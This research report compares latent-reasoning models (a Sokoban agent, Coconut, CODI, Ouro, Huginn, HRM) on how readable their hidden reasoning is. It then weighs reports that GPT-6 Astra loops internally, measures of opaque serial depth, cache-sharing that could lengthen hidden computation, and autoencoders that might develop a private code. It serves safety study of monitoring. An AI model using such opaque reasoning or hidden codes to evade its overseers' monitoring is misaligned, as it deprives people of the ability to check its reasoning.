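The Sokoban agent differs from a large latent reasoner in size, training and task, so any of these could explain why an experiment gives different results on the two. Systems that share some features with each can narrow down the cause. The table includes several that this report has not yet introduced. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small recurrent network that learns puzzles from their solutions, and HRM-Agent is a version that learns from reward to navigate mazes. Ouro-RLTT is an Ouro model with further reinforcement learning. "Coconut from scratch" refers to small models that learn a logic task with continuous thoughts and never see ordinary text.

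| System | What repeats | Reward | Language pretraining | Hidden reasoning trained on known steps | Parameters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Sokoban ResNet | Nothing | Yes | No | No | 3.1 million | Sokoban |
| DRC(3,3) | Layers, and state between moves | Yes | No | No | 1.3 million | Sokoban |
| HRM-Agent | Layers, and state between moves | Yes | No | No | 0.5 million | Mazes |
| HRM | Layers | No | No | No, only solutions | 27 million | Puzzles |
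| Coconut from scratch | Thoughts | No | No | Yes | 15 million (two layers) | One logic task |
| Coconut and CODI on GPT-2 | Thoughts | No | Yes | Yes | 124 million | Arithmetic or logic |
| Coconut and CODI on Llama 3.2 1B | Thoughts | No | Yes | Yes | About 1 billion | Arithmetic or logic |
| Ouro | All layers | No | Yes | No | 1.4 or 2.6 billion | General text |
| Ouro-RLTT | All layers | After pretraining | Yes | No | 2.6 billion | General text |
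| Huginn | Middle layers | No | Yes | No | 3.5 billion | General text |

Some of these systems differ in only one column of the table, but they also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as their training text or how long they trained. Comparisons between them are confounded, meaning a difference in results could have more than one cause.

### Size

Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which has roughly ten times as many parameters. They decoded the thoughts by forward chaining, which needs no answer key. With the larger model, the share of correct answers that came with a verified solution fell by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut but changed by at most 8 points for CODI. This difference suggests that size alone does not make thoughts harder to read.

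Another of their experiments offers a better explanation. They replaced each thought with its average over many problems, which removes any information about the current problem. The middle column below is each model's usual accuracy minus the resulting loss.

| Model | Usual accuracy | With averaged thoughts | Separate model that answers directly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 33.1% | 7.1% | 16.8% |
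| CODI, GPT-2 | 42.2% | 10.7% | 16.8% |
| Coconut, Llama | 35.7% | 29.9% | 30.1% |
| CODI, Llama | 56.0% | 31.0% | 30.1% |

Coconut on Llama loses only 5.8 points and still does about as well as a Llama model that answers directly. Most of its correct answers seem to need no reasoning in the thoughts, so there was less for forward chaining to find. The other three models lose at least 25 points. Four models are weak evidence for a general rule, but how much a model relies on its thoughts fits these results better than its size does.

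Size could still matter indirectly. Llama solves almost twice as many of these problems directly as GPT-2, which leaves less for the thoughts to contribute, and the intermediate working might reappear on harder problems. Training also differed, with the GPT-2 version of Coconut making 50 passes through the data and replacing the written steps in three stages, while the Llama version made 10 passes and used six stages. Shen and colleagues reported 45.3 percent for Coconut on Llama, nearly 10 points more than Dilgren and Wiegreffe obtained, so a differently tuned model might use its thoughts more.

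CODI did become harder to read in one respect. For three of the four models, the ten highest-ranked tokens hold at least 90 percent of the probability on a typical problem, but for CODI on Llama, reaching 90 percent takes the top 5,000. The method still works because the intermediate result tends to be the highest-ranked number, but a person who looks at only ten tokens sees much less of the distribution.

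In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained Coconut on GPT-2 and on three models from the SmolLM2 family, with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Removing every thought lowered accuracy on ProsQA, a set of logic problems, by at most one point at any size. This is a cleaner comparison because three of the models come from one family, but it can't show much about the effect of size because even the smallest model solves the task without thoughts.

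Ouro also comes in two sizes. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, counted a token as settled if its hidden state moved less than a quarter as far in the last loops as in the first. In the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, 93 to 96 percent of tokens settled, against 10 to 19 percent in the 1.4-billion one. Blayney and colleagues' finding that the smaller Ouro keeps drifting may therefore not hold for Ouro in general. The two models have the same width but differ in depth, with 48 layers in the larger model's loop and 24 in the smaller one's. Tuning the smaller model for written reasoning also raised its share of settled tokens to between 40 and 62 percent, without adding parameters.

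Probe accuracy does not change consistently with model size either. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) trained probes on about 5,000 questions to read a digit of the question from the model's state just before the answer. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The best probe was right 36 percent of the time on the smaller Ouro and 22 percent on the larger. On Qwen2.5, an ordinary transformer, accuracy rose from 19 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 43 percent at 7 billion. Testing only one family would therefore have suggested the wrong trend for the other, and extending either trend to a much larger model would be guesswork.

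### Gold traces and the natural-language prior

Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that continuous thoughts may be readable only because Coconut and CODI learned from gold reasoning traces. The traces determine which results are worth storing, while pretraining separately provides a format for storing them. When Coconut's training replaces a written "30" with a thought, the easiest useful vector to produce may be the one that already stands for 30. GPT-2's design makes this more likely because it uses the same matrix to read words in and write them out, so a thought returns to the model in the same space as an ordinary word.

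The Sokoban agent had neither advantage, since it was trained without example plans or any text, but linear probes still recover its routes. Hidden states can therefore be readable without gold traces. The result doesn't settle the narrower warning about vocabulary projection, because that method works only if the vectors are already close to words. The agent's grid layout may also help make its hidden states readable, as language does in Coconut.

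A model trained on the traces but not on language helps separate the two causes. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with 40 tokens. After $i$ thoughts, the model had to name the $i$th category on the path to the answer. The table compares models with and without their thoughts at test time.

| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---:|---:|
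| GPT-2, pretrained on text | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 96.2% | 16.0% |
| From scratch, 8 layers | 95.2% | 53.0% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The 12-layer model has the same depth and width as GPT-2, so size can't easily explain why only one of them depends on its thoughts. When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues projected the thoughts onto the vocabulary, the pretrained model put most of its probability on the final answer from the start. In the two-layer models trained from scratch, the correct next category had the highest probability, and neighbouring categories that did not lead to the answer kept a substantial share. The two-layer models' pattern looks much more like a search that uses its intermediate steps.

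The comparison is still badly confounded. The models trained from scratch had an easier version of the task, a tiny vocabulary and a different training scheme. That scheme may also exaggerate how much the thoughts compute. Picking at random between the two categories in the question would score 50 percent, so a score of 13.8 with no thoughts suggests that the model was naming some other category. It had learned to name a category further along the path after each thought, so without any thoughts it may have named one too early on the path.

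Some of the from-scratch models learned to write out the full reasoning before they switched to latent thoughts, and they too kept several categories as candidates. Learning from written steps therefore doesn't by itself produce the shortcut that the pretrained models use.

The best-controlled evidence about language training comes from Pythia-1B, an ordinary language model whose developers saved copies of it throughout pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave it an input that mixed the vectors $e_j$ of $k$ random tokens in equal parts:

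$$\tilde{e} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

They then measured the entropy of the output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates it on a few. With random weights, the entropy stayed close to its maximum. It fell gradually over pretraining. In the finished model, the last layers concentrated the probability on very few tokens for every value of $k$. The architecture and the test stayed the same, so training on text must have caused the change. However, nobody had trained the model to use such mixtures, and a continuous thought need not be a mixture of word vectors.

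If pretraining pushes hidden vectors towards single words, it makes them easier to read but worse at holding several options at once. The DRC had no such pressure, and in the level with two equally good routes, it kept both active for several ticks.

A model's depth and width, as well as its pretraining, can affect whether it uses its thoughts. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues kept the from-scratch models at about 15 million parameters while making them deeper and narrower. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy from 96.0 to 30.9 percent with two layers, but only from 72.4 to 70.0 percent with 12 layers. Because both models have the same number of parameters, a comparison by size would have missed this difference. A narrow hidden state may have too little room for several categories at once.

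### Latent reasoning learned in pretraining

Huginn and Ouro are the opposite case, because they were pretrained on language but had no gold traces for their loops. Dilgren and Wiegreffe expected vocabulary projection to do poorly on such models. Lu and colleagues had indeed found contradictory readings in Huginn, but Ouro turned out to be far more readable.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared the two with a method that follows how changes in an earlier state affect a later one. For an earlier state $h_v$ and a later state $h_t$, the lens is the average matrix of derivatives over 1,000 passages of text:

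$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying an earlier state by this matrix estimates what it contributes to a later state, and the output matrix then turns the result into words. One test prompt asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The prompt never mentioned Italy, but the lens found "Italy" inside Ouro's loops when the later state was at the end of the same loop. When the later state was in the next loop, the lens did not find the word, although both states contained it.

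Ouro's training explains this pattern well. Its developers applied the prediction loss at the end of every loop, so the state at each of those points has to be readable by the output matrix. Projecting the states at the end of the first three loops directly through that matrix matched the model's final choice of word up to 92 percent of the time. Projecting the state one layer before the end of the fourth loop matched it only 71 percent of the time. That state should be closer to the answer because it comes later in the computation, but no loss had trained it to be readable. Differences in size or data can't explain the result because both measurements come from the same model.

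Huginn is trained with a loss only on its final output, and the lens could read its states only within about two loops of the target. Wang and Reid also injected new concepts into the models' hidden states. Huginn named the injected concept in none of 97 trials, whereas Ouro could name such concepts. But edits that redirected a concept Huginn had computed itself changed its words 98 percent of the time, so a lack of connection between its hidden state and its words doesn't explain its failure to name injected concepts.

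Ouro and Huginn both learned from large amounts of text, so language training alone is not enough to make every hidden state legible. The loss at every loop is a good candidate for explaining why Ouro differs from Huginn, and the comparison within Ouro supports this explanation. The comparison with Huginn is weaker evidence because Huginn also loops only four of its layers, starts from noise and learned from different data.

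A model can produce readable words at the end of each loop without its reasoning steps being readable. Shalev Merin looked in the smaller Ouro for the intermediate result of sums such as $a+b-c$ when the model had to answer without writing it. The hidden state followed $a+b$ when the question called for addition and $a-b$ when it called for subtraction, but this signal accounted for less than 1 percent of the remaining variation and could have been the answer with $c$ added back rather than an intermediate result. Replacing the signal with the value from another problem changed the answer in 4 percent of cases, against 0.3 percent for a random edit. Edits to the DRC's box routes succeed far more often.

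Ouro's later loops may also have little left to do. Olszowiec and colleagues recorded when a model's top choice for each token of its answer stopped changing. In six of the eight looped models they tested, including all four versions of Ouro, 76 to 89 percent of tokens had their final choice after one loop. In Huginn, 33 percent did after one loop, and it took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90 percent. The top choice changed about equally often on easier and harder mathematics problems.

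The Sokoban agent, by contrast, benefits from extra thinking time on levels with longer solutions. But the two measures aren't equivalent, because most tokens in a written solution are easy to predict however hard the problem is, and averaging over all of them could hide a few difficult steps. A fairer comparison would look only at the tokens where the model has to work something out, as the Sokoban researchers looked at levels where a hasty push made them unsolvable.

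### Small puzzle solvers and training by reward

Like the agent, HRM is small and does not use language, but it learns from correct solutions instead of reward. *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?* (Ge and Liao, 2026) describes a faster module that updates its state several times while a slower one stays fixed. The slower module then updates and redirects the faster one. HRM learned from about 1,000 examples, and its intermediate predictions are easy to follow. In Sudoku, the number of broken rules falls from one reasoning step to the next, and in mazes the predicted path gradually becomes clearer.

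These pictures look much like the DRC's growing routes but probably have a different cause. HRM's training compares the prediction at every reasoning step with the correct solution, so each intermediate state has to produce a complete attempt at the answer, which the DRC's reward did not require. HRM's legibility is closer to that of Ouro, which also has to produce a usable output after every loop.

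Later work on HRM shows how easy it is to credit a model's performance to the wrong feature. Ge and Liao report that a flat eight-layer network, run repeatedly, did about as well on Sudoku as the two-module version. Sharing layers also cut the network from 27 million parameters to 7 million without hurting performance on Sudoku. The repeated computation seems to matter more than the hierarchy or the parameter count.

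HRM-Agent changes the training signal. Dang and Rawlinson (2025), in *HRM-Agent*, replaced HRM's output with estimates of the future reward for moving in each of four directions. They trained the estimate $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q'(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $s'$ is the next state and $Q'$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the network. When the episode ends, the target is just $r$. Nothing in this formula refers to a route.

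The agent learned to reach its goal in about 99 percent of episodes, and its paths were on average close to the shortest possible. It did this even though doors opened and closed at random and could block a good route. This shows that a recurrent network other than a ConvLSTM can learn to find routes from reward alone.

Dang and Rawlinson also compared agents that kept their hidden state between moves with agents that started each move afresh. In the random mazes, the agents that kept their state learned faster in four of five runs, even though training passed no gradients from one move back to an earlier one and so never directly adjusted the state to be useful later. Dang and Rawlinson suspected that the hidden state contained some or all of the route, and a half-finished route would probably still be useful at the next move. Probes for plans, like those used for Sokoban, would test their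 suspicion directly.

HRM-Agent has about a fiftieth of HRM's parameters, plays in smaller mazes and can carry its state between moves. Any of these differences could affect how it represents a route, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of reward.

Language models offer few better tests. In *Emergent Reasoning via Recursive Latent Reinforcement Pretraining*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Subbaraj, Abbes and colleagues add a small recurrent module to a language model and run the module several times on every token. The reward is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, which is already known from the text. This makes the method closer to ordinary pretraining than to learning Sokoban, where an agent acts and learns from the results. The method also applies a prediction loss at every step. If that kind of loss makes Ouro's states readable, this module's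 states should be readable too.

Ouro-RLTT had more conventional reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses probes on its hidden states during the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appears, to predict whether the answer will be correct. It reports that the prediction improves over the loops in four Ouro models, and that probes trained on one model work on the others without retraining. Reward training after pretraining may therefore leave much of the existing format intact. These results provide little evidence about a model that learns its hidden reasoning from reward in the first place, as the DRC did.

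### Loops that receive the input again

Olszowiec and colleagues found that looped models also differ in how they receive the prompt, and that this difference does not line up with size or training. Huginn's loop receives the prompt on every pass, as the DRC receives the board, while Ouro's loop receives it once and then has only the hidden state. In all three models of Huginn's kind, 98 to 100 percent of tokens settled, and the models tolerated starting noise fifty times as large as the normal starting state. In models of Ouro's kind, noise four times as large reduced the output to broken or unrelated text. Part of this gap in noise tolerance comes from the designs, because Huginn always starts from noise, while noise at the start of Ouro's loop damages the prompt itself.

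Ge and Liao describe a puzzle-solving model, a simplified relative of HRM, that feeds its starting state back into every pass. Without that connection, its performance on Sudoku dropped substantially. Ouro works without such a connection, but it has billions of parameters and runs only four loops, which leaves few chances to lose information about the problem.

Repeated input also affects how long an edit lasts. Wang and Reid found that concepts persist in Huginn because the model keeps recomputing them from the prompt rather than storing them. Their edits worked only when made within about two loops of reading the result. The DRC likewise tends to return to a better route once researchers stop inserting a poor one.

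But Ouro also rebuilds its original content on each loop, so an edit has to cover all the remaining loops to have its full effect. The prompt enters the loop only once, so repeated input can't be the whole explanation for this rebuilding. Ouro may recover the content from the hidden states of other words in the prompt, which the edit doesn't change. The agent's resistance to edits was a useful warning, for both kinds of loop, that changing one vector may not be enough to correct a latent reasoner.

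### Breadth of task

Sokoban is a narrow task, but its levels vary a great deal. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Understanding RL Vision* that this kind of variety is important for interpretability. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, and varied the number of training levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones and had more interpretable features. With few levels, an agent can rely on details that are useful only in those levels.

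From this they proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. In Sokoban, the walls and box positions change with every puzzle, so the hypothesis predicts interpretable representations of routes. The goal is always to put boxes on targets, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a separate, interpretable representation of the goal. This fits what researchers have found in the DRC, where representations of routes are clear but nobody has located an objective separate from the mechanism that constructs the routes.

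The Atari agents that could play from a fixed script support the same conclusion, since their games had no randomness. But they also differ from the Sokoban agent in game and network, so this comparison can't establish that variety was the cause.

HRM-Agent would make a better test because Dang and Rawlinson trained the same network with the same settings in two environments. One always has the same four rooms, and only the choice of closed door changes. The other has a new arrangement of walls in each episode, to make the agent learn to find routes in general. If routes were equally easy to decode from both agents, that would count against the diversity hypothesis, at least for planning.

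Variety along one dimension may not help with another. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson et al., 2024) reports that some recurrent maze solvers could solve larger mazes than those in training but failed when the mazes became harder in other ways. A network that fills in dead ends would have this weakness, because the method works at any size if there is only one path between two points but can leave several paths open in a maze with loops. The DRC has almost the reverse weakness, since its routes fade on large boards that present no new strategic difficulty. Success or failure on bigger puzzles is therefore a poor guide to how general an algorithm is.

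Knutson and colleagues also found that a recurrent network could keep cycling through different states after it had solved the maze. They measured accuracy and dynamics, not interpretability, so their work doesn't directly test the diversity hypothesis. But it gives a reason not to treat a settled hidden state as a sign that a looped language model has finished reasoning.

In language models, variety among the questions makes information harder to read from the model's state, a problem the hypothesis doesn't address. Shalev Merin made ten versions of each question that differed in one digit, and subtracted the model's average state across the ten to isolate the effect of the digit. A probe could then read the digit with an average accuracy of at least 79 percent in each of four models, which shows that the information was present just before the answer. An ordinary probe, which sees one question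 at a time, reached only 12 to 27 percent. More training data helped, but even with 45,000 questions the best result was 52 percent.

On bare sums, where only the numbers changed, the same kind of ordinary probe read both numbers at least 96 percent of the time. The variety of the questions, not the size of the model, made the digit hard to read. Sokoban boards are more like the bare sums, because every board has the same format and a feature means the same thing wherever it occurs. A broad training set may therefore give a language model more interpretable features while making each of them harder to pick out with a probe. A high probe score on Sokoban does not predict how well the same probe would do on a mixture of stories, code and conversation.

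## What can be observed of recurrence in frontier models

The latent reasoners compared so far are models that researchers trained themselves or could download. Companies do not release the weights of their most capable models, so outsiders can run almost none of the same experiments on them and may not know whether they contain a loop.

### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, as Huginn does. Its source was an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that looping is commercially appealing because it gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model. "Neuralese" is a common name for machine reasoning that people cannot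 read.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to the same post. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*, reports that Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later, and that he and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If Kahn's paraphrase is accurate, they effectively admitted that Astra loops.

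OpenAI's formal documents do not settle whether GPT-6 Astra is recurrent. The *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not mention recurrence. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a long chain of thought but gives no number of layers or loops. The card's change log, which runs to 29 September, lists no additions about architecture.

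So the public evidence consists of one anonymous source, a chief scientist who chose not to deny the report, and a journalist's paraphrase of what OpenAI's researchers said. Together these make some form of looping likely, but they don't show how many layers repeat, how often, or what the model carries from one token to the next.

There is less evidence about other companies. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays TechCrunch's account of The Information's report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. This evidence is third-hand, and the companies may have discussed the technique without using it.

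### Alarm and reassurance

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, responded with a string of expletives. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. All three were reacting to the first report, before Pachocki gave his figure.

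Greenblatt welcomed the figure but pointed out that it would also fit a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him asking whether OpenAI could get better results by running Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little further training. He also asked whether Astra is unusually good at reasoning without writing, and whether its design makes it natural to add far more depth in the next model. Several experts told Kahn they were less afraid of Astra itself than of other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

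The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka found all this overblown. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, he describes looping as a small architectural adjustment and gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, an open model with about three billion parameters. It runs the same 22 layers twice, which gives it the effective depth of a 44-layer model with the memory footprint of a 22-layer one. Its developers found that further passes brought barely any gains and made training much slower. Raschka adds that reusing layers doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning, though a looped model, like any larger model, may need to write less.

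Raschka's argument is sound for Astra's present depth. A 32-layer model that loops twice does no more hidden computation than a 64-layer model that runs once, and nobody objected when companies added ordinary layers. However, a developer might train a looped model at a few loops and then run it at many, whereas getting a deeper ordinary transformer means training one at great expense.

Results from open models suggest that improving a model by adding loops is harder than it sounds. Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops, and its accuracy without written reasoning was no better at 256. Later models use fewer loops, with four in Ouro and two in the still newer 20-billion-parameter model from *Loop the Loopies!*. This makes it less likely that companies will compete to reach hundreds of loops, though nobody outside them knows whether the same holds for a model of Astra's size.

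### Counting the layers

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains the arithmetic with a transformer of four layers. If layer 3 sends its output back to layer 2 until the pair has run three times, the data pass through

$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4$$

which makes eight layer applications. In general, a model with $a$ layers outside the loop and $m$ layers inside it, run $k$ times, applies $a + km$ layers per token, here $2 + 3 \times 2 = 8$. Then it has to write a token. If it needs more than eight steps in a row to solve a problem, some intermediate result has to go into the text.

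The Sokoban agent has no such limit. The DRC(3,3) makes nine layer applications per move and carries its hidden state into the next move. The median solution to a training level is 30 moves long, so a chain of computation can run through 270 layer applications with no text in between. The moves are visible, but the hidden state can carry information forward without encoding it in them.

| System | Layer applications per step | Longest chain without text |
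|---|---:|---:|
| Four-layer example | 8 per token | 8 |
| Huginn at 32 loops | 132 per token | 132 |
| Coconut on GPT-2, six thoughts | 12 per thought | 72 |
| DRC(3,3), 30 moves | 9 per move | 270 |

A DRC layer does much less computation than a transformer layer, so the table compares the systems' architectures, not their capabilities. It also lists the longest chain of layer applications that each design allows, and a trained network may not use all of it. For example, the DRC agent forms most of its plan in the first few moves, and five moves take only 45 layer applications.

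How each chain grows matters more than its total length. Huginn starts each token afresh from noise, so its chain gets longer only if someone adds loops. Coconut's chain grows with every thought, and the agent's grows with every move. The agent is therefore much more like a latent reasoner that thinks at length without writing than one that loops briefly within each token, even though Huginn's loop is closer to the DRC's in design. If the reports and Pachocki's figure are both right, Astra also loops briefly within each token.

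### What "depth" measures

Pachocki's figure is a ratio to GPT-4's depth, but OpenAI has never disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from one sentence on social media that Astra runs three or four loops, assuming that a single pass through its layers is somewhat shallower than GPT-4 but more than half as deep.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* tries to give the word a precise meaning, building on a measure from researchers at Google DeepMind. It treats the whole computation as a circuit of elementary operations and asks for the longest path that does not go through readable text. To count as readable, the text has to consist of ordinary tokens, written by a model that started out by learning to imitate human writing. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, a hidden vector of $d$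 numbers and a text of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because adding up $d$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 d$ rounds.

GPT-3 had 96 layers, vectors of 12,288 numbers and room for 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives $96 \times (56 + 11 + 17) = 8{,}064$. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had earlier estimated about 400 serial operations for the same model. Both counts are valid because they define an operation differently, but the definition affects how much computation a limit allows. Roger suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 operations. GPT-3 could loop 250 times before reaching that limit by his count, but only 12 times by Redwood's.

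A ratio between two models' depths is more reliable than a raw number, since most of the difference in counting cancels out, but it doesn't show whether a factor of two is small. Pachocki offered that factor as reassurance. Redwood Research, however, found that open models have hardly become deeper in recent years, so doubling the depth by looping would add as much depth as years of ordinary progress. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objects to setting a generous limit at all. The specialists he asked in circuit complexity, the study of what circuits of a given depth can compute, agreed that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low. If they are right, ordinary transformers already have room for a good deal of hidden reasoning.

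With continuous thoughts, a model's total depth is the depth of one pass times the number of thoughts. A scaled-up Coconut that reasoned for 1,000 steps would be 1,000 times as deep as a single pass, far deeper than anything in the dispute about Astra. The agent's depth grows the same way, so it belongs to the category that most worries Redwood Research in general-purpose models. The agent itself is no cause for concern because it only pushes boxes.

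### A loop that carries over between tokens

A looped transformer could also join the agent's category without adding any loops. When a transformer processes a token, each layer stores vectors in a key-value cache, where later tokens can look them up through attention. In an ordinary transformer, a layer looks up only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens. Information can move forward through the text or up through the layers, but never back to a lower layer, so even a path through a thousand tokens crosses each layer only once.

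*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that Huginn has an optional memory-saving mode that breaks this rule. Suppose the model runs ten loops per token but keeps only five cache slots. The sixth loop then overwrites what the first loop stored, so the next token's first loop reads a result from the previous token's sixth loop. This moves information from a late stage back to an early one, and it can happen again at every token. Each token adds about five loops to the longest path, so 200 tokens would allow a chain of about 1,000 loops, even though the model runs only ten loops per token.

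A model like this would still write text while it worked, but its reasoning would not have to pass through the words. The agent works in much the same way, except that it makes moves instead of writing tokens. Nobody has shown that Astra shares its cache this way, and one reader of the post recalled statements by OpenAI that seemed to rule out any recurrence. But Pachocki's figure does not rule it out, because he did not specify whether the depth was for one token or for a whole answer.

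### Testing Astra from the outside

Outsiders can still ask Astra questions and forbid it to write anything but the answer. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without chain of thought*, Rohan Subramani did this with 24 prompts, most of them puzzles that require several facts in sequence, and collected 540 answers each from Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. One group of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a certain airport is named after. Some versions of the question began further back in this chain of facts than others.

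| Starting point of the question | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The city of Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt, and Subramani estimates that it can manate four or five steps, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, which is expected if it is working through the steps, but each extra step also requires it to recall another fact. Sol failed 70 percent of the time on the shortest version, so some of Astra's lead may come from better recall of obscure facts. Both models scored zero on a code-breaking prompt.

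*Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* avoids the problem of recall by testing models on arithmetic in randomly generated programs. Four variables start with small values, and each line changes one of them, for example by adding two others together. The model has to state the final value of one variable without writing any intermediate steps. The post measured how many steps a model could follow and still be right half the time. Astra managed about four times as many as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4.

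Its author then noticed that Astra could sometimes guess the result of a long program, because multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others. Two stricter versions used only operations that don't skew the results this way, such as swapping two variables. All the models did worse on them, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that Astra can complete with a 50% success rate without writing out its reasoning. The rough estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. Earlier models managed two or three minutes, and the researchers had previously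 forecast that models would not reach 30 minutes until around the end of the decade.

A rough calculation makes these results easier to reconcile with a modest increase in depth. Earlier work on the same tasks, with open models, suggested that the time horizon doubles when the number of layers grows by a factor of 1.3. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings, which would require $1.3^{3.3} \approx 2.4$ times as many layers. Reaching 15 minutes would require 1.8 times as many, and reaching 40 minutes 2.7 times. So a model about twice as deep as its predecessors could have made most of the jump. However, the 1.3 comes from a confounded comparison, and extra loops probably help less than new layers because repeating a layer doesn't let the model store more knowledge. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, not with Sol.

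Subramani suspects that looping is unusually good for hidden reasoning, perhaps because each pass gives the model another chance to look up a fact. He reports that OpenAI instead attributes the change to Astra's greater intelligence, not to recurrence or training against written reasoning. He finds this unsatisfying because greater intelligence must still work through some mechanism. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing a lot.

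Looping alone is an unlikely explanation. Huginn loops 32 times and gets only about 5 percent of school arithmetic problems right when it cannot write out its steps, and the smaller Ouro shows only faint traces of intermediate results in its hidden state. If Astra's loops matter, they do so in combination with its size or training. Only OpenAI could separate these causes, by training a version of Astra without the loop and giving it the same questions.

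### Turning activations into text

Behavioural tests can show that Astra computes something between the question and the answer, but not what. A company that has the weights can try to read the activations directly. One recent tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which the first compresses its input and the second tries to restore it. Here the compressed form is written language. The first network $E$ turns an activation vector $h$ into a passage of text, and the second network $D$ tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone, so training reduces the difference between

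$$h \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{h} = D(E(h))$$

An autoencoder can be trained on activations alone, without anyone knowing what the vector means, so in principle it could be used when a model is writing an essay as well as when it is doing arithmetic. Forward chaining, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe used on continuous thoughts, works only on arithmetic with definite intermediate results, and plan probes require a record of later moves.

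An autoencoder of this kind can reconstruct a vector well from text that does not describe it accurately. The two networks train together, so they could develop a private code in which a phrase stands for something unrelated to its ordinary meaning. Redwood Research describes an extreme case in which a model passes its vectors from step to step through such an autoencoder, using passages long enough to restore them almost perfectly. The model would appear to reason in English but would be doing the same thing as Coconut, so Redwood Research does not count this text as readable.

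One way to test for a private code is to have someone else reword the passage before the second network sees it. If the reconstruction stays good, the information is probably in the meaning of the words. A stronger test, modelled on the Sokoban experiments, is to change one claim in the text, convert the edited text back into a vector, put that vector into the model and check whether its behaviour changes to match. A description that passes both tests can still omit something the model uses, if that part of the vector contributes little to the reconstruction error.

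Google's DiffusionGemma has another kind of hidden reasoning. It starts from a rough draft of a whole passage and refines it over several rounds, carrying hidden vectors along with the text. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue that they can often work out what those vectors encode. Redwood Research considers such work worthwhile but doubts that it can fully replace written reasoning, and expects it to become less effective as models grow.

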